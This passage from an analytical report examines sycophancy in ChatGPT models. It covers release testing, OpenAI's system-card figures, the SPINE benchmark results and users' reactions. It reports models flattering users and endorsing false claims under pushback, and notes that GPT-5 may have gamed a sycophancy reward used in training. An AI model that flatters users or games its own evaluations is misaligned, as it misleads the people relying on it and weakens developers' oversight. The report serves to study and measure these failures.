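The developer should pause, even though about six of every seven pauses would turn out unnecessary. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so this policy would have meant about one pause a year. For a product that changes every day, it would mean far more pauses.

Good scores should reduce testers' doubts only if they measure the quality in question. If testers had thought the model was worse at arithmetic, a good mathematics score would have been a reasonable answer. But if they thought it was too eager to please, high approval ratings did not answer the concern, because a model with that fault would be expected to get them.

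Giving testers a permanent veto has other drawbacks. They may dislike a style only because it is unfamiliar, their tastes may differ from those of users, and nobody else can easily check their impressions. A developer could instead let testers pause a release until someone has tested their specific concern. The test need not take long. If the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 10% to 20%, scoring about 200 conversations with each version would have had an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

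### Sycophancy in later releases

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

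OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first detailed figures on sycophancy in August 2025. On an offline test in which lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on that measure. The A/B tests at least used real traffic, and this time they measured sycophancy directly instead of relying on users' approval.

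Outside tests found a smaller improvement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study also found that GPT-5's API results in October 2025 were the reverse of those from a similar test in August, so a single measurement can quickly become outdated.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy but covers related harms. It reports how often replies complied with safety policy in long simulated conversations designed to be difficult. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. On self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because online experiments showed no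 increase in undesirable replies. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave online results more weight than a warning. This decision was easier to justify because the online experiments tested for the harm itself, though they could still have missed a rare one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in these simulated conversations.

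*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides current, independent figures comparing sycophancy across models. A language model played a user who was wrong and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The table shows the percentage of 100 false claims and 100 stereotypes that each model ended up endorsing.

| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
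|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 claims per model that the model failed to correct in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its result. Still, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures on false claims.

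The simulated user in *SPINE* is always wrong, so a model that never changed a correct first answer would get a perfect score. A stubborn model is not useful, so developers need to know both when a model gives up a correct answer and when it accepts a valid correction. SycEval, one of the benchmarks that Yang, Zehr and colleagues used, records the two separately.

### Whether the correction cost anything

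Some users disliked the less sycophantic model. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes the uproar when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, to which some people had become emotionally attached. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them protested (Fortune, 2026).

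ChatGPT kept growing despite any loss of approval. Its weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to 1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Such growth has many causes, so it doesn't show that users preferred franker answers.

The effect of the sycophancy work on other scores is also unclear. Compared with GPT-4o, the fast GPT-5 model had a 26% lower rate of factual errors, but it did worse at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's and at avoiding two kinds of prohibited content. GPT-5 was a new model, so these differences cannot be attributed to the sycophancy work. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the sycophancy reward and one without, and compare their accuracy, their user ratings and how readily they accept valid corrections. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports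 no such comparison.
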